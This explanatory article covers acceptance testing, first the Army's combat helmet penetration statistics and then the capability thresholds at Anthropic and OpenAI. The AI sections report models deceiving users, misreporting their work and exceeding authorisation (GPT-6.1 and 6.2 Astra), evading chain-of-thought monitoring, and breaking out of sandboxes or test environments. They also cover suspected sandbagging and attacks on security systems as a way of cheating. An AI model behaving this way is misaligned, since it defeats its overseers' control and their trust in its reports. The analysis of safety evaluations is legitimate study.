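The Army introduced the Advanced Combat Helmet in 2002. Before production starts, a maker submits sample helmets for a *first article test*, which checks the design and the manufacturing process. Samples from each production batch then go through a *lot acceptance test*. In both tests, technicians mount a helmet on a clay-filled dummy head and fire 9 mm bullets at the front, back, crown and each side. A shot counts as a penetration if it makes a hole through the shell or leaves a piece of the bullet in the clay.

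The Army's testers have no practical way to measure how far a stopped bullet got, according to the National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014). A helmet that barely stops a bullet therefore scores the same as one that stops it easily. (The Council is an advisory body, unrelated to the nuclear regulator with the same initials.)

The original first article test used four large helmets. Technicians kept one at room temperature, heated one to 160°F, cooled one to −60°F and soaked one in seawater. They fired five shots at each helmet, and the design failed if any of the 20 shots penetrated. These numbers did not come from any known statistical model, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Advanced Combat Helmet Technical Assessment* (2013).

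In 2007 the Secretary of Defense asked the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to take over the rules for testing body armour and helmets. The Director's office published its rules for testing helmets in December 2010. They required five shots at each of 48 helmets, 12 in each of four sizes. To pass a design, the results had to show with 90% confidence that it would stop at least 90% of shots. The office called this the 90/90 standard, and it allows up to 17 penetrations in the 240 shots.

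### Calculating the chance of passing

The chance that a fan passes its test depends on a bell curve. A test that counts failures needs the binomial distribution instead. Suppose every shot has the same probability θ of penetrating, whatever happened on the other shots. The chance of exactly k penetrations in n shots is

P(k) = C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n shots penetrate. If the test allows up to c penetrations, the chance of passing is P(0) + P(1) + … + P(c).

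The 20-shot test allows no penetrations, so a helmet with penetration probability θ on each shot has a (1 − θ)^20 chance of passing. If θ is 5%, the chance is 0.95^20, or 36%.

The probability of passing the 240-shot test is the sum of 18 binomial terms, one for each number of penetrations from 0 to 17. A helmet with a 5% penetration probability averages 240 × 0.05 = 12 penetrations, with a standard deviation of √(240 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.4. The limit of 17 is about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and the helmet has a 94% chance of passing.

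The same calculation explains the limit of 17. If θ is 10%, the average is 24 penetrations, with a 7.6% chance of 17 or fewer and an 11.6% chance of 18 or fewer. So 17 is the highest limit that gives a helmet with that θ less than a 10% chance of passing.

| True penetration probability | Passes with 0 in 20 | Passes with up to 17 in 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 36% | 94% |
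| 10% | 12% | 8% |

The National Research Council compared the two tests at these three points. Its figures for the 5% row, about 38% and 95%, are slightly higher than those from the formula. The operating characteristic curves cross at a penetration probability of just over 9%, so the larger test is stricter than the old one only for helmets worse than that.

The 90/90 standard fixes only one point on the curve relating a helmet's penetration probability to its chance of passing. Different tests can meet the standard, allowing no penetrations in 22 shots, up to 5 in 96 (used for the newer Enhanced Combat Helmet) or up to 17 in 240. To have a 90% chance of passing, a maker needs a penetration probability of about 0.5% in the 22-shot test, a little over 3% in the 96-shot test and more than 5% in the 240-shot test. With more shots, a maker can aim much closer to the 10% limit and still be confident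 of passing.

The formula assumes that θ is the same for every shot, although helmets differ by size and some spots may be weaker than others. The Department of Defense Inspector General objected to the pooled calculation for this reason. The National Research Council varied θ modestly between shots in numerical experiments and found that this barely changed the chance of passing.

### How good the helmets were

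The test office gave the committee results for 12,174 shots at Advanced Combat Helmets.

| Test | Shots | Penetrations |
|---|---|---|
| First article tests | 1,125 | 0 |
| Lot tests, maker A | 5,422 | 5 |
| Lot tests, maker B | 2,872 | 0 |
| Lot tests, maker C | 1,285 | 2 |
| Lot tests, maker D | 1,470 | 0 |

Overall, 0.06% of shots penetrated. Even for maker C, which had the highest rate, the National Research Council calculated with 90% confidence that the true probability was no more than 0.4%. It used 0.5% as a cautious figure for current helmets. The 5% probability in the earlier table is ten times that figure and more than 80 times the observed rate. The 10% on which the test office based its limit is more than 170 times the observed rate.

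### The dispute of 2012

In June 2012, Representative Louise Slaughter wrote to the Secretary of Defense that a test allowing 17 penetrations posed "an unacceptably high risk". She pointed out that a penetration could kill a soldier, and that the Pentagon had recalled 44,000 helmets in 2010 because of questionable manufacturing.

J. Michael Gilmore, the director of the test office, replied in July that the old test had demonstrated almost the same level of protection, since no penetrations in 20 shots shows with 90% confidence that a helmet stops at least 89% of shots. Testing 48 helmets instead of four made it less likely that a poor design would pass because of an unusually good sample. It could also show whether performance varied with size, temperature or maker. The National Research Council reprints both letters.

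Gilmore also wanted to reject fewer acceptable designs. Under the old test, a lighter helmet that met the 90/90 standard could easily fail, and soldiers in Afghanistan cared about every ounce they carried. He said this was his concern, rather than manufacturers' profits.

Slaughter's comparison of 17 with zero was incomplete because, as Gilmore correctly argued, the number of shots matters as much as the number of failures. A helmet with a 3% penetration probability has a better than even chance of passing a 20-shot test that allows no penetrations. Gilmore's claim that the new test reduced the risk of accepting a substandard helmet is also correct if "substandard" means a 10% penetration probability. If it means 5%, the new test raises that risk from 36% to 94%.

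In one explanation, he wrote incorrectly that helmets that exactly met the standard, and had withstood 22 shots, would be penetrated about 17 times in 240 shots. A helmet with a 10% penetration probability would average 24 penetrations. One that averages 17 has a penetration probability of about 7%, and would withstand 22 shots only about one time in five.

The larger sample also did less to expose weak spots than he suggested in his letter, because the pass rule pooled all the results. The Department of Defense Inspector General showed that a design could pass even if all 17 penetrations came from the 60 shots at room temperature. A helmet that let through one shot in five when cold, but none otherwise, would have about a 96% chance of passing. The test office agreed to look for such clusters of penetrations and to fire more shots where it found one.

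The 10% figure came largely from body armour, for which the test office already used a 90/90 standard. The old helmet test also came close to meeting that standard. The test office told the Department of Defense Inspector General that it wanted a common standard partly because the public might ask why one kind of protective equipment had a lower standard than another. The Army's programme office had filed nine objections to the first draft in 2010, warning that a test that tolerated any percentage of penetrations could have unintended consequences. The test office answered that "discussion will occur", but the Inspector General found no evidence that it did. The programme office later accepted the 90/90 standard because the old test came so close to meeting it.

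### Whether an easy test leads to worse helmets

The National Research Council worried about how helmet makers would balance a high chance of passing against other requirements, such as weight. *A Review of Combat Helmet Acceptance Testing*, a set of slides on the committee's findings, reports that a helmet has a 90% chance of passing if its penetration probability is about 0.5% under the old test or 5.5% under the new one. A maker could therefore save material or weight, let penetrations become ten times more likely, and still have a 90% chance of passing the new test. The committee concluded that the larger test might remove the incentive to keep helmets as good as they were, and that the old test was better in this respect.

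There was little chance to observe whether this prediction was right. The Army's two 2012 production contracts, for 180,000 helmets in total, kept the old test because the new one did not apply to designs that had already qualified. Four designs had gone through the larger tests, three with 240 shots and one with 96, and none was penetrated.

The lot tests would also have limited how far quality could fall. Under the test office's 2012 rules, technicians fire 65 shots at samples from each lot of more than 500 helmets and accept the lot if no more than one penetrates. By the binomial formula, a maker whose helmets had a 5% penetration probability would usually pass the first article test but fail the lot test on about 84% of its large lots. To pass on nine lots in ten, it would need to reduce that probability to about 0.8%.

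This weakens the argument that the first article test would have led to much worse helmets. Even so, 0.8% is about 14 times the observed rate, and it is wasteful to approve a design and then reject most of what the maker produces. The Department of Defense Inspector General thought the lot rules were also too loose for an item soldiers' lives depend on. Those rules were based on a tolerable failure rate of 4%, while the makers were already working to 0.4%.

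The National Research Council committee did see one helmet get worse on another measure and still meet a 10% standard. Testers also measure the dent a helmet makes in the clay when it stops a bullet, and the limit at the crown and sides is 16 mm. After a design change to a Marine Corps helmet, 8 of 144 shots to those areas exceeded the limit, although none had before. The committee calculated with 90% confidence that the true rate was no more than about 9%, which is just inside the standard. It couldn't tell whether the helmet or the way it was tested caused the increase.

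### Stricter tests

In 2012, with the test office's approval, the Army added a first stage to the test for a lighter version of the helmet. If any of the first 22 shots penetrates, the design fails. Otherwise technicians fire the other 218 shots, and the design passes if no more than 17 of those penetrate.

A helmet has to pass both stages. With a 5% penetration probability, it has a 32% chance of passing the first and a 97% chance of passing the second, or 31% overall. Nearly all the screening happens in the first 22 shots, and the rest mainly show how the helmet performs at different sizes and temperatures. The National Research Council thought this test restored the incentive to keep helmets at least as good as current ones, and considered it a reasonable short-term solution.

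The committee also showed how to design a test from two requirements. Suppose helmets with a 0.5% penetration probability should pass at least 90% of the time, and helmets with a 5% probability should pass at most 10% of the time. A test that allows no penetrations needs 45 shots to meet the second requirement, but then the good helmets pass only 80% of the time. Allowing one penetration in 77 shots meets both requirements, because the good helmets pass 94% of the time and the poor ones just under 10%.

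The committee offered the 77-shot test only as an illustration, because its task did not include recommending a specific test, and it advised looking at the rest of the curve before adopting one. A helmet with a 2% penetration probability, four times the cautious estimate for current helmets, would still pass the 77-shot test more than half the time.

In October 2014, after the committee's review, Hester and Freeman, two analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposed keeping all 240 shots and reducing the limit from 17 penetrations to three. To catch clusters, their paper, *Applying Risk Analysis to Acceptance Testing of Combat Helmets* (2014), would also allow no more than two penetrations in the 60 shots for any one helmet size or environment, or in the 48 shots at any one location on the helmet.

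| True penetration probability | Two-stage test | Up to 1 in 77 | Up to 3 in 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 2% | 64% | 54% | 29% |
| 5% | 31% | 10% | 0.2% |

The last column applies only the overall limit of three, and adding the separate limits would lower its values a little. This test passes more good helmets than the old 20-shot test, and almost no poor ones. The test office was right to want a larger sample, which can reduce both false rejection and false acceptance, as a more accurate meter does for the fan. However, it mistakenly based the limit on helmets with a 10% penetration probability, far worse than any that makers were supplying.

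The National Research Council also wanted testers to report more than whether a design passed. A design with one penetration in 240 shots and a design with ten both pass the test office's version. But the first result shows with 90% confidence that the penetration probability is below 1.6%, while the second shows only that it is below about 6%. If testers calculated this upper bound after every test, the Army could see helmets getting worse long before any failed.

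Counting failed helmets instead of penetrations would also help, since five penetrations of one helmet suggest a different problem from one penetration in each of five helmets. The committee found that allowing one failed helmet in 16, with five shots at each, screens designs about as well as allowing one penetration in 77 shots.

### Choosing a limit without injury data

Helmets have no equivalent to the stairwell fan's safety limit, the airflow below which smoke is predicted to reach the stairs. The National Research Council found no data linking the probability of penetration to the amount of injury, and so "no scientific basis" for limiting that probability to 10% or any other value.

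*A Review of Combat Helmet Acceptance Testing* sketches how such data could produce one. For a soldier whose helmet has been hit,

P(death) = P(death if penetrated) × θ + P(death if not penetrated) × (1 − θ)

If researchers knew the two death rates, the Pentagon could choose an acceptable chance of death and solve for θ. A 2018 Defense Department study of 77 helmets shot in combat may have made one of those rates easier to estimate. According to Police Magazine, a trade publication, the study found that 74% of complete penetrations were fatal. If that rate applied to the test bullet, and if nobody died when the bullet failed to penetrate, a 0.5% penetration probability would mean about four deaths per 1,000 hits, and a 10% probability would mean 74.

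However, those combat figures may not apply to the test. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the rifle fire soldiers most often faced could penetrate the Advanced Combat Helmet, which was designed to stop fragments and 9 mm bullets. Someone would still have to decide how many deaths per 1,000 hits to accept.

The committee recommended that, until better data existed, the limit be set so that new helmets would be at least as hard to penetrate as current ones. Makers have already shown they can meet this standard, and it makes a large decline in penetration resistance easy to notice. The AI safety benchmark AILuminate also grades models relative to existing ones.

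But today's helmets may be stronger than soldiers need, and a limit based on their performance could then keep out a lighter helmet that would serve soldiers better. Gilmore's concern about weight was reasonable for that case. The National Research Council accepted that a lighter design might justify more penetrations, but wanted the Pentagon to study the benefits before accepting the extra risk. Under the 240-shot test, a maker could accept that risk on soldiers' behalf even if nobody had decided that the lighter helmet was worth it.

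It is unclear which penetration limit the Army has used since the review. The test office had said it would update its rules as data came in, and Hester and Freeman refer to a draft of new ones in October 2014. The US Army's *Helmet, Advanced Combat, Second Generation (ACH Gen II)* (2015), the purchase description for the successor helmet, still requires first article and lot tests but leaves the acceptance criteria for each lot to the contract.

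## AI capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

The helmets the US Army bought performed far from the test's limit, and that margin would shrink only if a maker changed the design. AI models improve with almost every release. A model passes a rule-out test by scoring below the threshold for a dangerous capability, so each improvement brings the next model closer to failing.

Anthropic and OpenAI test models against capability thresholds before releasing them. A model that reaches a threshold can usually still be released, but the company must first add safeguards. These include *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Since 2025 both companies have also added safeguards to models that had not clearly reached a threshold, because they could no longer show through testing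 that the models were below it.

### A margin that shrinks with each release

Suppose a test of a hazardous skill has an acceptance threshold of 50 points. Each new model's true score is 6 points higher than the last model's, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Model | True score | Standard deviations below the threshold | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 5 | almost 100% |
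| Second | 36 | 3.5 | 99.98% |
| Third | 42 | 2 | 98% |
| Fourth | 48 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Fifth | 54 | −1 (above it) | 16% |

The first three models are almost certain to pass, and the fourth could easily pass or fail. The fifth is over the threshold but still has a 16% chance of passing, which would be a false acceptance. To get any warning before the fourth model, the developer has to track the scores, which climb by about 6 points each time, rather than only passes and failures.

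A pass must also stay valid until the next test, so the acceptance threshold must allow for capability growth before then, much as a valve's tolerance must allow for drift. If a skill becomes dangerous at 60 points, a developer that tests every model might subtract 6 points for growth from one model to the next and 8 for two standard deviations of test error, which gives a threshold of 46. If the developer tests only every second model, it must subtract 12 points for growth, and the threshold drops to 40. Faster progress also lowers the threshold, because capability grows more between tests.

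### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable.

Early versions of Anthropic's policy used two buffers to account for capability growth between tests. The company had to test again after a certain increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or after a certain time. Compute is a convenient stand-in for capability because a company knows how much it has used before running any test. The time limit covers improvements that need little extra training, such as better tools and prompting methods.

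The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) sets out a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment, and then a decision about the model's capabilities. It also provides for a follow-up assessment and, if necessary, restrictions on deployment and further scaling.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer uses this sequence as its framework. Its main parts are recommendations for the industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports with their own rules on timing and outside review. The safety levels now appear in an appendix of notes, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

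According to AiNews, one reason for the change was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". The company had hoped that thresholds fixed in advance would give the industry clear points at which to act together, but this had not fully worked out. The shrinking margin in the table suggests why, since it is much harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold when it is close to it.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

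Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes the launch as the policy's first real test, because the model had done better than earlier ones in internal tests at advising novices on biological weapons.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 protections as applying to models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Significantly" and "basic" are matters of degree, so a test has to define both in measurable terms.

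One of Anthropic's tests was a controlled trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the method:

- Each group had eight to ten participants, whom Anthropic recruited through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor.
- They had up to two days to draft a comprehensive acquisition plan.
- The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other group could also use Claude, with its safeguards removed.
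- The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

The comparison measures the model's *uplift*, which is how much better people do with it than without it. Removing the safeguards was the right choice for a rule-out test. With them in place, a low score could have come from refusals, and evaluators would have learned little from it about what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards.

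With groups this small, chance has a large effect on the result. Suppose two groups of nine people average 30% and 60%, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The measured uplift is twofold, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. The quality of a written plan also may not predict success in the laboratory, because someone with an excellent plan might fail there and someone with a poor one might learn from mistakes.

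The other evidence was mixed. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that red-teamers, the experts who probed Opus 4 for dangerous abilities, "noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". But the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. On short computational biology tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier.

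Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action". It said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out because of the model's improved knowledge and capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

This works like a laboratory's guard band. Anthropic did not treat an unclear result as a pass, and accepted the risk of a false rejection, in this case adding safeguards to a model that didn't need them. But a laboratory calculates the width of its band from a known measurement error, while Anthropic relied on an overall judgement about several kinds of evidence.

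Applying ASL-3 as a precaution was a fairly small burden. One part of the standard makes the model's weights harder to steal, and the other targets a narrow set of weapons-related misuse. Anthropic expected the second part to affect very few ordinary requests. Delaying the launch until the company had settled whether the model required ASL-3 would probably have been a greater burden. Ho and Berg also question whether these tests measure the real risk from amateurs. This is another reason for caution, because if the tests don't measure that risk well, running more of them would not have resolved the doubt.

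Once a company treats a model as having crossed one threshold, it turns to the next. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum for the model's first update, has a section headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". The relevant margin was now between the model's performance and the ASL-4 threshold.

### Weapons thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, now use two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

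In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about them. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available directly only to vetted users.

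Anthropic held its September judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards from the previous Fable model. With Opus 4, it had applied the next set of protections because it couldn't rule out the relevant capability. The two decisions may be consistent, because replacing a rare expert is much harder than helping a novice, and the newer model may have been far from able to replace one. The card's summary doesn't specify how much uncertainty would be too much.

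The results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, show how hard it is to judge where a model stands relative to CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which participants worked for up to 16 hours on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

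The time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5. But no report from any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 often overestimated how new its ideas were. A threshold based on time saved might therefore lead to a different decision than one based on feasibility. The blogger agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know which result, if higher, would have changed the decision.

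### A twofold speed-up in AI research

Anthropic defines its threshold for AI research numerically, as a sustained doubling of the pace of AI research because of AI. The worry is that developers' ability to understand and control new models might not keep up.

In July Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not reached this point and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. In September it said Mythos 5.1 was speeding up the company's research in line with current trends. Outside testing by METR, which evaluates AI models, was consistent with that.

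METR then estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. A few days later, Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Thezvi objected that no one could be confident of this after reading METR's report.

The central estimate is 5% below the threshold, but the upper estimate is 50% above it. If Anthropic had applied the reasoning it used for Opus 4, it would have had trouble ruling out that the threshold had been crossed.

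Anthropic has a possible defence, because METR's estimate was for a newer internal model and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the one before it. Thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability, but a small difference could matter when the estimate is so near the threshold. It is also unclear how long a speed-up has to last to count as sustained. Publishing the figure of two made the disagreement easier to see but didn't settle it.

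### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. The second version, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches either threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

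The company began treating uncertain cases as High in 2025. In June it set out how it would prepare for models that were approaching the High threshold in biology, and in July it applied that rating to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. It later said it was planning "as though each new model" could reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level in two ways:

- The model can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using *zero-day* flaws, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
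- The model can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

Six months later, on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for an unreleased model, Astra, because of strong test results over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

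In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model could do damage during testing, before its release.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Under the framework, either of two conditions is enough:

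- The model can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Neither condition contains a number. "Many" systems could mean five or fifty, and OpenAI had to decide from several kinds of evidence.

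Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so the company built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

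The perfect score was limited evidence because it gives only a minimum for the model's ability, just as Boeing's test of the 787, in which the wings never broke, gave only a minimum for their strength. The score can't show how far above the threshold the model is, or whether the next model is better. The expert work was better evidence because it resembled what the threshold describes.

The provisional rating gave OpenAI 25 days to strengthen its safeguards before it confirmed the rating. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra would have spent those days under rules meant for a less capable model.

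Critical is the framework's highest level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, also received this rating on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra received it on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a further level. Without one, customers and officials can no longer tell from a rating whether a new model is slightly or vastly more dangerous than Astra.

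GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public after rating it High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI still rated it High in biology, but said it had started preparing for models that cross the Critical threshold there too.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unpublished bar

High and Critical ratings depend on what a model can do, and a company can respond to them by adding safeguards. OpenAI also has a standard for how a model behaves, and in September 2026 a model did not meet it.

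OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Jain said anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off, and described the bar for models that go to users as "extremely high" in comments carried by Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

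A new model is usually more capable than its predecessor, but it may not behave better. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's successor then fell short on related behaviour.

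"Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, but outsiders can't check this because Jain gave neither a score nor a threshold. The owners of steam isolation valves who didn't record leak rates created the same problem.

The missing number matters more because OpenAI went on to release another model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, 6.2 behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before acting.

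Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for shelving 6.1. The newer model may have been much better than 6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, in which case releasing it was consistent with the earlier decision. Alternatively, OpenAI may have accepted a somewhat lower standard because it had stronger safeguards around the model. Published scores for all three models would show which explanation is right.

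### When to treat doubt as a crossing

The argument for precaution is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss if it has and goes out without the extra safeguards, and C the cost of those safeguards. If they would prevent the loss, adding them is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, the company should add them whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 1%, rather than wait until a crossing is more likely than not.

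A model's score can also be misleadingly low, which makes a pass less reassuring. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a sealed environment meant to confine the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also mentioned a suspected test more often than those of earlier Claude models, so some of the improvement might disappear outside the test.

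Capability tests have a similar weakness. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one outside group found large gains in biology since GPT-6 Astra, another found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model's ideas were weak. Thezvi suspects the model recognised the tests and underperformed (*sandbagging*), but the disagreement could also come from differences between the tests. Either way, a low score isn't enough to rule the capability out.

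The formula's weakness is that nobody knows L. If the possible loss is a pandemic, L can be so large that even a tiny chance that a model has crossed the threshold would justify safeguards, and test scores would not affect the decision. Planning as though every new model will be High comes close to this, although a company can still use test results to choose how strong the safeguards should be.

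The drawbacks of precaution are easier to observe. Anthropic chose what it called a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks may have added little protection. As with a more accurate meter for the stairwell fan, better classifiers can reduce false alarms without letting more dangerous requests through.

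OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Much of this disruption affects people who find and fix software flaws, because their requests look like an attacker's. Anthropic and OpenAI both reduce it by loosening restrictions for approved users.

Precaution also slows development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one form of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. The ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 were far less burdensome. A company therefore has more reason to hope that a model is below a threshold when reaching it would require measures as burdensome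 as OpenAI's in August.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

The companies that lose out when a model fails a test also write the test and can revise it. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. According to Fortune (2025), the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. At the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for not yet saying how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

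Sixteen months later, OpenAI had to work out much of that response while Astra was in training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Anthropic replaced the structure of its own policy in February 2026 and had revised it several more times by July.

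Companies may revise a threshold for reasons other than avoiding it. Relief-valve owners had good reasons to replace their 1% tolerance, and a threshold from 2023 may describe the risks of 2026 badly. But the valve owners had to submit an analysis to the NRC, which could refuse the change, while Anthropic and OpenAI approve their own changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin, but the companies still choose most of the values.

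The published thresholds also differ in how precisely an outsider could check them.

| Threshold | What it requires | Number in the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningful help for a novice making a known weapon | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Doing the work of rare experts on new weapons | None |
| Anthropic, AI research | Sustained speed-up from AI | Twofold |
| OpenAI, High cyber | Remote zero-day attacks, or help with stealthy intrusions | None |
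| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Zero-day attacks on many hardened systems, or new attacks from start to finish | None |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Superhuman research agent, or much faster model improvement | Fivefold, for the second condition |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within authorisation and reporting work accurately | None given |

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up is too permissive, given that Anthropic uses twofold. It also points out that OpenAI measures progress in "generational" model improvements without defining a generation. In the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's framework that no outside group had evaluated.

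The article proposes that OpenAI stop when METR's time horizon reaches two months and that an independent body do the measuring. A model's time horizon is the working time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This threshold would be easier to check than a generation of progress, but somebody would still have to justify choosing two months rather than one or four.

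On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on resolving disputes and publishing results. Assessors with that access could find out how far GPT-6.1 Astra was from the threshold and whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same one.

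## AI test scores too uncertain to place above or below a threshold

An AI test score has measurement error, like a reading from the stairwell fan's meter, so assessors who know a model's exact score and the threshold it had to meet might still be unable to tell whether the model belongs above or below it. Part of the error is due to chance and shrinks as the test gets longer. The rest comes from faulty tasks, cheating and the way evaluators run the model, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

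### An 80% pass mark

Suppose a coding assistant must be able to complete 80% of a certain kind of task, and its true success rate is 82%. The evaluators can't try every possible task, so they draw 400 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the score, which is its standard deviation over many such tests, as

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. For this assistant it is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400), or 1.9 percentage points. The margin between its true success rate and the pass mark is 2 points, only about one standard error.

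If any score of 80% or more passes, this adequate assistant fails about one time in seven. An inadequate one with a true rate of 78% passes about 18% of the time.

The evaluators can add a guard band by requiring the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be above 80%:

s − 1.645 × SE > 80%

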